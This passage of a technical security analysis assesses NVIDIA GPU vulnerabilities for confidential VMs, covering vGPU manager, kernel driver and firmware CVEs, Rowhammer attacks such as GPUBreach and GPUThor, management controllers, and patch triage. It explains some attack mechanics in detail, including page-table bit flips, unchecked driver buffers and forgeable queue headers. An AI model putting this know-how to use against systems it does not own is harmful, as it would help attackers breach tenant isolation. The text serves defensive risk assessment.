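2. It is not active in any confidential mode that NVIDIA has documented. The August 2025 release notes list only passthrough modes, NVIDIA's template for confidential containers rules out vGPU, and the company's July 2026 description of its eight-GPU Blackwell modes counts whole GPUs.
3. Whether an outside attacker can reach the code no longer matters, because the component is absent.
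4. The effect of a successful attack doesn't matter for the same reason.

The verdict of "does not apply" is based on the component's name and NVIDIA's documentation, so the lack of detail in the description doesn't affect it. The verdict would need reassessing if NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode that shares one GPU among several VMs.

According to the August 2025 release notes, one server can now support several confidential VMs. Each VM still gets its own GPU. But if a provider also ran the vGPU manager on such a server, another tenant might use CVE-2026-47574 to take over the host. That tenant would then have the operator's powers, which confidential mode is built to withstand, and could try any second flaw reachable from the host. CVE-2026-47574 would not break the isolation by itself, but it would put more people in a position to attack it.

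Confidential Bare Metal is another special case because the tenant's own host software is inside the trust boundary, so a tenant who ran the vGPU manager there would need the fix. Every operator who rents out shares of a GPU in the ordinary way also needs it, and the score of 9.9 is a good reason for them to apply it quickly.

### When to patch everything without triage

Some defenders would skip the questions and install every fix as soon as it appears. After the October 2025 bulletin, heise advised administrators not to wait too long, even though there were no reports of attacks. TechRadar reported that NVIDIA urged users to apply the May 2026 fixes without delay.

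Their best argument is that the published descriptions are poor. For CVE-2026-24201, Enginsight lists a score of 5.8, with a difficult attack and low impact on confidentiality. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) lists 7.1, with an easy attack and high impact on confidentiality. Both pages give nearly the same two-sentence description. If security databases' ratings of the same flaw differ this much, a customer's guess about whether the host can reach a particular function is unlikely to be reliable.

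Triaging the flaws may also take more work than installing the update. NVIDIA delivers driver fixes as a complete new version, so customers can't install only the serious fixes. A customer could spend days assessing the 98 driver flaws in the September bulletin and then install the same driver they would have installed without assessing any.

Security scanners add to the pressure to update. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* describes a check that relies on the version number the software reports and does not test for the flaws. A company that keeps an old version because an attacker can't reach the flaw will still have to explain the warning to its auditors.

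But updating immediately is also risky, especially for firmware. NVIDIA warns in its release notes that version 1.6.0 of the HGX Hopper firmware made GPUs and NVSwitches more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus when someone cycled the server's power. Version 1.7.0 fixed this. Installing 1.6.0 on a whole fleet at once would have exposed every server to the problem.

A security team can do some triage without knowing how an attack works, based on what its sites run. In OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security team of a research computing network told its sites about May fixes for the GPU driver, Triton and TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA's software for speeding up language models). It judged the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to those sites.

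Skipping a patch because a server is on a closed network is a riskier shortcut. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company asked whether it had to patch such servers, given that the attack needs local access. A local attacker is already logged in to the machine or has taken over a program on it. A closed network makes that access harder to get by keeping out strangers on the internet, but it doesn't fix the flaw.

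A customer should install every patch for the driver in its own VM image without triaging the flaws first. The customer controls the image, can test the new version before using it, and gets all the fixes at once. Patching is most urgent when several users share the VM or it runs code the customer doesn't fully trust.

Triage is the better policy for firmware and anything else that the operator installs. The customer can't apply the fix, so it has to decide whether to keep sending data to the machine until the operator does. If a flaw lets an attacker outside the VM break isolation, the customer should stop. If the flaw only lets code inside the VM weaken isolation, the customer can reasonably continue if it trusts everything that runs there. An availability flaw is a reason to have spare capacity elsewhere.

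When the verdict is "cannot be told", the decision depends on how much harm a leak would do. A model's weights can't be recalled once they are copied, so their owner should treat an unclear flaw as one that breaks isolation until NVIDIA or an outside researcher shows otherwise. A customer whose data loses its value within days might accept the risk for a short time, especially if refusing unpatched machines would shut down its service.

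Even a customer who patches everything on the first day may still need to know whether a flaw broke isolation from outside, because an update can't undo earlier leaks. If it did, the customer has to replace any keys and passwords that the VM handled while the old version was running.

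## Flaws in the kernel driver inside the confidential VM

NVIDIA's kernel driver runs inside the confidential VM, and a flaw in it matters even to a customer who mainly worries about the operator. The driver holds the keys that protect traffic with the GPU, and Gu and colleagues found that even CUDA gets its keys from the driver. An attacker who takes over the driver gets those keys and can also read the memory of every program in the VM, including prompts and model weights.

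Even a small leak is dangerous because a key is at most a few dozen bytes long. If a driver flaw exposed the right key to the operator, the operator could decrypt all the recorded bounce-buffer traffic that used it. Protected PCIe cannot replace its keys while running, so that traffic could go back to the start of the VM. CVE-2026-24196, from the May 2026 bulletin, lets a local user read memory out of bounds, but its description does not specify which memory.

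### How programs in the VM and the host reach the driver

On Linux, programs use the driver by opening device files and sending requests called ioctls. Bastide (2025), who analysed the driver for the security company Quarkslab, notes that unprivileged users can open most of these files. NVIDIA intends its own libraries to send the requests, but its published source code includes everything a programmer needs to send them directly. An attacker therefore needs only an ordinary account with GPU access, or control of a program with that access.

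How much an attacker gains from a driver flaw depends on who uses the VM. If one customer runs a single inference server there, an attacker who has taken over that server can already read the prompts and the model, because the server handles both unencrypted. A driver flaw also gives the attacker access to the rest of the VM, including other programs, the keys and the software that requests attestation reports.

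When several users share a VM, a driver flaw can give one user access to everyone else's data, because confidential mode does not isolate the users from each other. Gu and colleagues found that all channels on the same copy engine even share keys.

The host cannot send ioctls, but it can supply some of the data that the driver reads:

- **Shared memory.** The unencrypted headers in the queues between the driver and the GSP include a sequence number and the number of queue entries that each message fills.
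- **Device registers.** The hypervisor controls the VM's access to the GPU's registers and could return false values. The driver uses one register to find the newest report of a GPU memory fault.
- **Signals that appear to come from the GPU.** SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its completion signals reach the driver unprotected. A host could forge the signal that SEC2 has finished wiping a block of memory.

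Encryption protects message contents but not these positions, lengths and signals, and the driver has to use some of them before it can check anything else.

### Use after free, out-of-bounds writes and race conditions in the 2026 bulletins

CVE-2026-24187 is a use after free, so an attacker who controls what fills the released memory can make the driver act on false data. NVIDIA scored it at 8.8 on the assumption that an attack can spread beyond the vulnerable component. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) lists the vGPU manager, which runs on the host, as well as the ordinary Linux driver, and this may be why. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-24190, which has a score of 7.8 without that assumption, doesn't list the manager. If the manager explains the difference, 7.8 would also be a fairer score for CVE-2026-24187 in a confidential VM, which doesn't use the manager.

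Cybersecurity Help describes CVE-2026-24193 as an out-of-bounds write that occurs while the driver processes input, but does not identify the input. CVE-2026-24192 has a similar effect but results from a faulty number conversion.

In one common form of race condition, the attacker changes a value after the driver checks it but before the driver reads it again to use it. CVE-2026-24191 works this way but affects only the Windows driver. In CVE-2026-24199, the compiler or processor reorders memory instructions, and the only impact listed in its description is a system crash. Races matter in confidential mode because the host can change shared memory at any moment. To be safe, the driver has to copy each value into private memory, then check and use only the copy.

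CVE-2026-24194 and CVE-2026-24195 affect Unified Virtual Memory (UVM), the part of the driver that automatically moves data between CPU and GPU memory. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates-NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers and vGPU Software* (2026) describes both as input validation flaws that lead to denial of service, and scores each 7.1. That score is too high for the description, because under CVSS 3.1 a local attack from an ordinary account that only crashes the system scores 5.5, or 6.5 if the damage spreads beyond the component. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24194* instead describes faulty permission handling that might let a user gain privileges or read data. It is safer to assume that CVE-2026-24194 can do more than cause a crash until the descriptions can be checked against NVIDIA's own record.

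The September 2026 batch is harder to assess. Security NEXT places the batch's 98 driver flaws in the kernel mode layer and firmware, among other places, but does not give a count for each. The flaw types include use after free, out-of-bounds reads and writes, integer overflow, and type confusion, in which code treats one kind of data as another. A flaw of any of these types might be exploitable by programs in the VM, by the host, or by both.

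The table below gives verdicts for two kinds of confidential VM. In the first, one customer runs only programs it trusts, so an attacker inside the VM must first take over one of those programs. In the second, several users can run their own GPU programs.

| Flaw | One customer | Several users |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24187 (use after free) | Cannot be told. The ordinary account in its score suggests an inside attack, but a host attack remains possible. | Weakens isolation from inside, and possibly from outside |
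| CVE-2026-24190 (missing permission check) | Weakens isolation from inside | The same, but any user could try it without breaking in first |
| CVE-2026-24192 and CVE-2026-24193 (memory overwrites) | Cannot be told, because the source of the input is unknown | Weakens isolation from inside, and possibly from outside |
| CVE-2026-24194 (UVM) | Cannot be told, because the descriptions conflict | Cannot be told, but one user can at least crash everyone's work |
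| CVE-2026-24195 (UVM) | Affects availability only, if the description is complete | The same, with every user affected |
| Kernel-layer flaws of September 2026 | Cannot be told for the batch as a whole | Assume that some weaken isolation from inside |

The UAE notice lists R570 and R590 among the driver branches affected by the vulnerabilities in the May bulletin, but MITRE's records for CVE-2026-24187 and CVE-2026-24190 give fixed versions only for R535, R580 and R595. Someone who runs eight B200 GPUs on driver 590 should therefore plan to move to a fixed R595 version rather than wait for an R590 patch.

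### What Quarkslab found in the open kernel modules

Bastide's analysis is much more detailed than a bulletin entry because it traces two flaws to the functions that contain them. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules since 2022. Bastide found both flaws while manually examining how the modules manage memory.

CVE-2025-23300 is in the UVM module. A program can request memory that belongs to no particular GPU. When the program tried to map that memory through UVM, the driver dereferenced a null GPU pointer, and the kernel killed the program. CVE-2025-23280 is a use-after-free in the main module. During many operations, the driver keeps a temporary record on the kernel stack and links it into a global index. If a crash interrupts the operation, the kernel frees the stack, but the index still points to the freed memory.

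Bastide used the first flaw, which looks like a denial of service on its own, to trigger the second, and went on to read and write kernel memory from an unprivileged process. His attack is a good reason not to dismiss other driver flaws that NVIDIA describes as crashes. Linux can be set to halt after such a crash, which would have stopped this attack but caused an outage.

Bastide demonstrated the attack on a laptop with a T550 GPU and driver 570.86.15, outside confidential mode. Gu and colleagues ran the same driver version in one of their confidential VMs, so the vulnerable code was not limited to laptops. The published attack would need changes to work there, because it used the laptop's webcam to help arrange kernel memory, and a server VM has no webcam. The attack is also likely to fail on a busy machine, and it leaves most of the NVIDIA driver unusable.

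Quarkslab reported the flaws on 18 June 2025. In July, NVIDIA replied that it could not reproduce them, and on 8 August it asked Quarkslab to wait until mid-January 2026 before publishing. Quarkslab objected that this went well past the customary 90 days, but agreed to move its deadline from 23 September to 23 October. NVIDIA included both fixes in its October bulletin, about 16 weeks after the report. It did not tell Quarkslab beforehand, and at first it credited Quarkslab with finding only one of the flaws. Quarkslab published its analysis and a working demonstration on 14 October.

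heise lists the fixed Linux versions from that bulletin as 535.274.02, 570.195.03 and 580.95.05. The fix for the first flaw adds the missing check. For the second, NVIDIA wrote a safer way to store the temporary record but seems to have used it in only one function. Quarkslab warns that the other functions may still be vulnerable if some new flaw makes them crash midway, though it did not test this.

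The security company LevelBlue has analysed CVE-2026-24190 in the Windows driver, but confidential mode does not support Windows guests. LevelBlue warns that such flaws may let an attacker compromise the host when a VM has direct access to the hardware (passthrough). In that setup, though, the driver runs in the guest's kernel, so taking over the driver does not by itself give an attacker access to the host.

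### Rowhammer attacks that end in the driver

In 2026, researchers combined driver flaws with Rowhammer, an attack that exploits a weakness in memory chips. The chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that accesses one row of memory very rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until bits there flip. This works even if the program has no permission to access those rows.

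Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used such flips to take control of a whole computer from an unprivileged GPU program. The attack has two stages:

1. The program flips a bit in the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory that each program can use. It can then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.
2. The program uses the GPU to alter messages in the driver's buffers in CPU memory. The driver does not check one of the altered values properly and overwrites part of its own kernel memory, which lets the attacker become administrator.

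The second stage worked even with the IOMMU switched on. This hardware limits which parts of CPU memory a device can access, but it has to let the GPU write to the driver's own buffers. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. For some of these, the source code includes a check that is compiled only into debugging builds, so the driver that customers install lacks it.

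The full attack ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, with error correction (ECC) switched off. The researchers found 34 bit flips across six memory banks, nine of which were suitable for the attack. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours on average, and taking over the GPU's memory then took 17 seconds. On an L4 server card and an RTX 3080 laptop card, the researchers saw no flips, so they simulated them to test the driver stage.

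The driver stage worked on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The last of these contains the fixes for Quarkslab's flaws, so a driver fully patched in October 2025 was still vulnerable to this attack. The team informed NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. The paper does not name a driver version that fixes the missing checks.

Two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, appeared at about the same time. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GeForge works only with the IOMMU disabled. Both depend on GDDR6 memory. ECC stopped all of these early attacks because they seldom flipped more than one bit in the same small block.

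*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame that limit by hammering the target's neighbours much harder than the other rows. With ECC off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The best earlier attack produced 758 on the A6000.

ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. Three flips can look like a single error, which the hardware then miscorrects. On the A6000 with ECC on, the team caused 94 detected errors and one silent error across four banks. They used the silent error and the driver attack from GPUBreach to gain administrator privileges with the IOMMU on. Some detected errors were also usable, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after one, but the team demonstrated this route to the host only with the IOMMU off. Preparing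 the attack took four days.

Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on the A6000, because their cloud provider did not let them enable it on the other three cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly attributes the result with ECC enabled to all four.

The team disclosed GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a notice in August. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026) summarises NVIDIA's advice, which is to enable both ECC and the IOMMU, monitor memory errors, and use data-centre products where security matters most. According to OSG, NVIDIA maintains that a properly configured IOMMU can block the route to the host or substantially limit it. It is safer to assume that the IOMMU only limits the route, because the silent error worked with the IOMMU on. GPUThor has no CVE number, so customers who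 track only CVEs will miss it. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, because the bits flip in the hardware.

### What Rowhammer means for confidential mode

None of this work shows an attack on a GPU in confidential mode. GPUBreach lists confidential mode as "Unknown" among its affected settings. The H100 uses HBM, memory stacked next to the processor, and GPUThor found no bit flips on the HBM cards it tested, which is encouraging but does not prove that HBM is immune. According to GPUBreach's summary, NVIDIA's earlier Rowhammer notice indicates that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

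Even if an attacker flipped bits in an H100, confidential mode might block the second stage. Gu and colleagues describe a rule in this mode that stops GPU programs from reaching memory outside protected GPU memory. If the rule still holds after an attacker has altered the page tables, the program could not write to the driver's buffers, but nobody has published a test of this. The first stage alone might still expose other users' data in a shared VM.

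In the experiments, the driver ran on the computer's own operating system, so an attacker who took over the driver gained control of the host. In a confidential VM, the same steps would give the attacker control of only the guest. That would be disastrous for the customer, but it would not help a tenant break into the operator's server.

### Could the host attack the driver directly?

Nobody appears to have published an attack in which the host takes over NVIDIA's driver inside a confidential VM. Gu and colleagues came closest, but they did not show that the host could run code in the VM.

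The GPUBreach findings still give customers a reason to worry. An ordinary program needed Rowhammer to write to the driver's buffers, but the host of a confidential VM can already write to those in shared memory. Whether the host could exploit the driver's missing checks depends on how confidential mode protects each value.

Reports of GPU memory faults are probably safe. The GPUBreach paper lists more than a dozen fields in these reports that the driver reads without proper checks. But in confidential mode, the GSP encrypts each report and the driver verifies it before reading the fields, so the host should not be able to forge a report.

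The message queue is more worrying. GPUBreach altered the number of entries a message fills, and Gu and colleagues found that number in the unencrypted header. They also say the driver copies a message into private memory before verifying it, so verification may come too late to prevent an overflow during the copy. But neither team tested this in confidential mode, and the driver may have checks there that the papers do not mention. It is therefore unknown whether the attack would work in that mode, and owners of valuable model weights should assume it would.

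Drivers for other devices also have flaws of this kind. Programmers wrote most device drivers on the assumption that the hardware was trustworthy, which no longer holds in a confidential VM. *VIA* (2021) analysed the interfaces between protected VMs and their devices and reported bugs in device drivers.

### Hardening against malformed input

Linux developers have already changed some drivers for this reason. The patches that *VIA* cites include support for untrusted devices in virtio, the standard interface for virtual disks and network cards. Another patch, for the virtual network card vmxnet3, moves the driver's internal records out of memory the device can access. These changes protect only those drivers, so NVIDIA has to do the equivalent work in its own.

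NVIDIA's confidential mode authenticates the contents of messages and keeps most of the queues that launch GPU work in protected GPU memory. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue headers as well. The GPUBreach paper recommends that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted, copy the data to a separate buffer, and check its size and range before use. This would also help against a malicious host if the driver also checks the size before copying.

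Customers can't add these checks to a driver they only install, but they can reduce the number of people who can attack it. The simplest way is to give users who don't trust each other separate confidential VMs. Within a VM, only accounts that need the GPU should have access to its device files. When there are many VMs to update, OSG recommends starting with shared systems and those that run code from outside. Customers also have to keep their own record of the driver version in each image, because GPU attestation does not measure the kernel driver.

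## Flaws in firmware that runs on the GPU

GPU attestation measures the GPU's own firmware, but some of that firmware also produces the attestation report. An attacker who controls that part may be able to forge the report.

Gu and colleagues studied the GPU's processors through their exchanges with the driver and did not break into any firmware. Anyone assessing a firmware flaw therefore has to infer from the affected processor's job what an attacker would gain.

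### What an attacker gains at each layer

The link keys in the table are the 44 keys that encrypt or sign traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU.

| Layer | Could code there read protected memory? | Could it use link keys? | Could it falsify measurements? | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP | Probably, by approving altered GSP firmware | Probably, in the same way | Probably, for whatever starts later | Yes for its firmware, no for its permanent boot code |
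| VBIOS | Unknown | Not directly, because the keys don't exist yet when it loads | Unknown | Yes, once the operator installs it |
| GSP firmware | Yes | Yes, possibly all 44 | Possibly | Yes, with a new driver in the VM image |
| SEC2 | Probably | Yes, its own six | Yes, if it signs the report | Probably, but not if the GPU's identity key has leaked |
| Copy engines | Yes | Yes, 32 in total | No known role | Perhaps only through a workaround |

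An attacker who controlled the FSP would gain power mostly indirectly, by approving an altered GSP loader and so choosing everything that runs on the GSP. NVIDIA can replace the FSP's firmware, but a flaw in the permanent code that checks this firmware would last as long as the chip. Boards with a separate root-of-trust chip have some protection, because that chip also checks the FSP's firmware.

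The GSP firmware is probably the most useful target for an attacker. When the driver needs data from protected memory, the GSP reads it, encrypts it and copies it to shared memory. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP over the lifetime of one confidential VM, and 453 of them were reads. Malicious code on the GSP could read protected memory without a request from the driver and leave the data unencrypted where the host can see it.

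The GSP also takes part in the handshake that creates the master secret from which all 44 link keys are derived. Gu and colleagues say in one passage that the handshake happens before the main firmware starts and in another that it happens afterward, so it is unclear which part of the GSP's firmware handles the secret. If the loader handles it, a flaw in the main firmware might expose only some of the keys.

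The GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, so a program in the VM has to go through the driver to attack it. The host has two possible routes:

- **Queue pointers.** The GSP has to read these from shared memory to find its next command.
- **Start-up sizes.** The driver calculates how much GPU memory the firmware needs, and the loader reads these figures before it reserves the memory. NVIDIA can't sign the figures in advance because the driver produces them at start-up. Whether the host can change them depends on where the driver stores them and what the loader checks.

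SEC2 matters most for attestation. According to NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can read the device identity key, a secret that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. But the certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted tie the GPU's identity to permanent code in the GSP, so it is unclear how SEC2 and the GSP divide the work. If the identity key leaked, an attacker could sign convincing attestation reports for a machine with no confidential GPU. No update can change the key, so NVIDIA would have to revoke that GPU's certificate, and revocation protects only customers whose software checks NVIDIA's revocation service. An attacker who controls SEC2 might also stop the GPU's memory from being wiped before the next tenant uses it.

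The copy engines are also allowed to copy data unencrypted, but only within protected memory or within unprotected memory. A flaw that allowed an unencrypted copy from protected to unprotected memory would expose prompts and weights to the host. Gu and colleagues describe the FSP, the GSP and SEC2 as microcontrollers, but not the copy engines. A flaw in the copy engines may therefore be in their circuits, in which case NVIDIA could at best change the driver or the GSP's firmware to avoid the faulty operation.

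NVIDIA guards against altered early firmware by having the GPU derive the key that signs attestation reports from its burned-in secret and measurements of specific firmware, so changing that firmware changes the key. This does little against an attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware after it has started, because the GPU has already taken its measurements and derived its key, and both still look correct. An attestation report can therefore be authentic even though an attacker controls the firmware it describes. The customer's best protection is to insist on a firmware version without the flaw.

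### CVE-2024-0141, a flaw in the VBIOS

CVE-2024-0141 is a rare example of a published flaw in the VBIOS of a GPU that supports confidential mode. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025), dated 6 March, scores it 6.8. An attacker with a tenant's access to the GPU can write to an "unsupported registry", which probably means a hardware register, one of the small storage cells that control the chip. The only listed result is denial of service. The NVIDIA bulletin that covers this flaw also covers CVE-2024-0114, in the HMC.

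The flaw affects eight-GPU Hopper HGX boards with these firmware packages:

| Package version | NVIDIA's build name |
|---|---|
| 1.3.0 and 1.3.1 | HGX-22.10-1-rc57 |
| 1.3.2 | HGX-22.10-1-rc59 |
| 1.4.0 | HGX-22.10-1-rc63 |
| 1.5.0 | HGX-22.10-1-rc67 |

Version 1.6.0 is the first with the fix, but because of its power-cycling fault, operators are better off with 1.7.0 or later.

Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025) describes the attacker as a remote administrator and not as a tenant. Both descriptions may be right, since a tenant usually administers its rented VM and logs in over a network. The score supports this. Under CVSS 3.1, a simple network attack that needs administrator rights and only stops the service scores 4.9 if the damage stays within the vulnerable component. If the damage spreads, the calculation is:

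(2.287 for the ease of attack + 3.993 for the impact) × 1.08 for the spread = 6.78, rounded up to 6.8

Other combinations also give 6.8, so this is only a plausible reconstruction. If it is right, NVIDIA believed that a tenant could disrupt something beyond the VBIOS. That might concern an operator who rents the eight GPUs on one board to different customers.

For a confidential VM, this flaw affects availability only. It is relevant because every GPU mode uses the VBIOS and the affected boards are the ones that support Protected PCIe. But an attacker needs access to the GPU, which in confidential mode is assigned to the customer's VM, and an administrator of that VM gains nothing from a crash. The operator could use the GPU between customers, but would gain nothing from a crash either.

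The verdict depends on NVIDIA having found the worst effect. Neither notice identifies the register. If it were one that controls the firewall around protected memory, for example, a tenant's write to it might expose protected data. The register scan by Gu and colleagues doesn't help, because it tested which registers the host can read, not which ones a tenant can write to.

An availability flaw alone is a poor reason to refuse a machine. A customer who still wants to check for the fix has to ask NVIDIA or the operator which VBIOS came with HGX package 1.6.0, because the notices give the version of the whole package, while the attestation report identifies the VBIOS.

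### The firmware entries of September 2026

Press coverage of NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin gives little detail about its firmware entries. Security NEXT mentions them without saying how many there are, and HardverFokusz.hu doesn't mention them at all. Their number, who can reach each flaw and what an attacker would gain are therefore unclear, so the verdict on the group is "cannot be told".

It is also unclear which GPUs are affected. The older GPUs in HardverFokusz.hu's report are the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, which lack confidential mode, so a firmware flaw limited to them would not apply to a confidential VM. But newer GPUs may be affected too, so dismissing the firmware flaws on this basis would be unwise.

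Anyone who goes through the bulletin entry by entry should look for three facts about each firmware flaw:

- **The processor and GPU generation.** A flaw in the GSP firmware of Hopper or Blackwell deserves the most attention, because that firmware can read protected memory.
- **The source of the input.** If the firmware mishandles a queue pointer or a file in shared memory, the host may be able to attack it. If it mishandles a command that only the kernel driver can send, the attacker probably has to take over the VM's kernel first.
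- **The result.** Code execution on the GSP could expose the keys, and even a limited memory leak is serious if the memory contains one. A hang affects only availability.

An attack from inside the VM can still expose data to the operator outside it. If a malicious program in the VM used a GSP flaw to copy link keys into shared memory, the host could read them and decrypt traffic from every other program that used those keys.

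Customers can install fixed driver-loaded firmware without waiting for a verdict, but they depend on the operator for firmware stored on the board.

### What a flaw in the root of trust looks like

The clearest examples of flaws in NVIDIA's lowest firmware layers come from DGX Spark, a small desktop computer built around the GB10 chip, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The notices on these flaws don't mention a confidential mode, and the confidential modes that NVIDIA has documented are for data-centre GPUs, so DGX Spark may not have one. Its flaws also don't show that an H100 or B200 has the same weaknesses.

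The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) of 26 November lists 14 flaws in DGX Spark. One is critical, two are high, eight are medium and three are low. Twelve of them concern a component called SROOT. The notice doesn't explain the name, but it probably refers to a secure root of trust, the code whose checks the rest of the system depends on. Some of the SROOT flaws are:

| Flaw | Severity | What goes wrong | Listed results |
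|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-33187 | Critical | A privileged user can reach protected areas of the chip. | Code execution, disclosure, tampering, denial of service, escalation of privileges |
| CVE-2025-33189 | High | The firmware writes out of bounds. | The same |
| CVE-2025-33192 | Medium | An attacker can read arbitrary memory. | Code execution, disclosure, denial of service |
| CVE-2025-33193 | Medium | The firmware does not check integrity properly. | Code execution, disclosure, denial of service |
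| CVE-2025-33197 | Medium | The firmware follows an empty memory address. | Code execution, denial of service |

On an ordinary desktop, the privileged user is usually the owner, so CVE-2025-33187 is less alarming than it sounds. In a data centre, the privileged user might be the operator. If a GPU in confidential mode had a similar flaw that the host could reach, the verdict would be "breaks isolation from outside", because the flaw would let the operator into the areas that the hardware is supposed to close off.

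CVE-2025-33193 is a faulty check in a root of trust, which has to verify other code before that code runs. NVIDIA's notice lists code execution as a possible result. On a confidential GPU, a similar mistake might let altered firmware start with measurements that appear valid. NVIDIA thought CVE-2025-33197, a crash-type error, might also let an attacker run code, so such errors in firmware shouldn't be dismissed.

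Every DGX Spark version before the OTA0 update had the flaws. Since an update fixed them, the faulty code, or at least a way around it, was in firmware that NVIDIA could replace. An update might not have been able to fix a flaw in permanent boot code.

NVIDIA disclosed more flaws in DGX Spark's firmware in August 2026. *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw that lets a privileged attacker write out of bounds and gives it a score of 8.2. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-47626* places the flaw in the UEFI, the firmware that starts the main processor and loads the operating system. Canada's Cyber Centre lists DGX Spark versions before 1.110.13 as affected.

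Without the CVSS discount for needing administrator rights, which an operator already has on its own host, the same flaw would score 9.3.

### Why the public record contains so few GPU firmware flaws

NVIDIA is disclosing more flaws, but few of them clearly concern GPU firmware. stack.watch, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 418 NVIDIA flaws in 2026 by mid-November, up from 174 in all of 2025. None of its 50 newest entries, published between 13 October and 17 November, is for a flaw in GPU firmware. The only product on its list of affected products with "firmware" in its name is the Titan V, which has one flaw.

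These counts understate the true number. The product list omits DGX Spark, and the September firmware flaws appear in a bulletin for the display driver. Even so, GPU firmware has far fewer published flaws than the driver. Either the firmware has few flaws, perhaps because it is small and NVIDIA checks it well, or outsiders can't examine it well enough to find them.

The first explanation is plausible for the earliest boot code, which has a narrow job. NVIDIA also says it has written some security-critical firmware in SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove code is free of certain errors, including out-of-bounds writes. Such proofs might not catch a design mistake such as CVE-2024-0141, which let a tenant write to a register that should have been off limits. NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team also looks for flaws, but the company's acknowledgements don't show how much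 of the team's work concerns GPU firmware.

The main GSP firmware is harder to call small. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on the channel between the driver and the GSP. Each type that the firmware accepts is another input it has to check, and the firmware also manages memory, reports faults and handles encryption keys.

There is better evidence that the count of known firmware flaws is low because the source code is secret. Quarkslab found its two driver flaws by reading source code that NVIDIA had published. Of the 50 newest flaws on stack.watch, 22 are in Slurm, AIStore and Megatron-LM, three programs with public source code. Researchers can also analyse compiled firmware, but that takes longer. Gu and colleagues added logging to the kernel driver, but researchers can't do the same to the firmware on a production GPU, because the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has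 signed.

Outsiders find flaws in NVIDIA firmware when they can examine it. NVIDIA credits Alex Matrosov with finding CVE-2026-47626, the UEFI flaw in DGX Spark, and three other flaws, including CVE-2026-24262. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) lists CVE-2026-24262 among the flaws fixed that August. UEFI is an industry standard, so researchers can reuse tools and experience from other computers, which they can't do with the GSP or SEC2.

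For the GSP firmware, the second explanation is therefore more convincing, and a customer should not take the lack of published flaws as a sign of safety. For the permanent boot code, there is too little evidence to favour either explanation. NVIDIA could make outside review easier without releasing its source code. Gu and colleagues ask it to explain what the registers that remain visible to the host are for. If NVIDIA also listed the registers that a tenant can write to, researchers could more easily check whether CVE-2024-0141 was an isolated mistake.

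## Flaws in management controllers, switches and fleet software

An operator can reach a GPU through the BMC on the server's motherboard or the HMC on NVIDIA's HGX board, without using the host's operating system.

### What a management controller can do to a GPU

Besides controlling the power and updating firmware, someone logged in to the BMC of an ordinary server can read the GPUs' temperatures and performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects could be catastrophic if the wrong person gets this access. Confidential mode takes away only some of these powers:

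| Action | In confidential mode | Would attestation reveal it? | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power or reset the GPU | Still possible | No, but the customer would notice the interruption | Stop the service |
| Read sensors | Limited to basic health data | No | Perhaps infer when the GPU is busy |
| Read performance counters | Blocked, except in a development mode called CC-DevTools | The customer should check which mode is on | Nothing, if the mode is correct |
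| Install different GPU firmware | Possible if NVIDIA signed it | Yes, for the VBIOS | Install an old version with known flaws |
| Install different BMC or HMC firmware | Still possible | No | Disrupt the server or report false health data |
| Use the hardware debug port (JTAG) | Blocked | Attestation includes a debug status | Nothing, unless a flaw reopens debug access |

A firmware change takes effect only at the next GPU reset, because the hardware prevents any change to firmware that is already loaded. Alibaba Cloud tells its customers that the host can still reset a confidential GPU but can't read the data on it. After an unexpected reset, a customer should repeat the attestation before sending more data, because the GPU may have started with older firmware.

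The risk from sensor readings is harder to judge. According to NVIDIA's firmware history for the DGX H100, BMC version 24.01.05 gave operators more detailed readings of the GPUs' energy use. If those readings stay available in confidential mode, an operator could at least tell when a customer's model is working. Nertney and Mandakolathur present the limits on management access as a defence against side channels, but they don't say whether the health data still visible to the operator includes energy readings.

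### CVE-2024-0114 and control of the HMC

In March 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the HGX management controller (HMC) on eight-GPU Hopper boards. According to the description reproduced in GCVE (2025), someone with administrator access to the baseboard management controller (BMC) could also become administrator of the HMC. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) classifies the flaw as CWE-1244, in which a debug setting exposes an internal part of a device to someone who shouldn't reach it. An attack would therefore probably go through a debug interface that NVIDIA had left too open.

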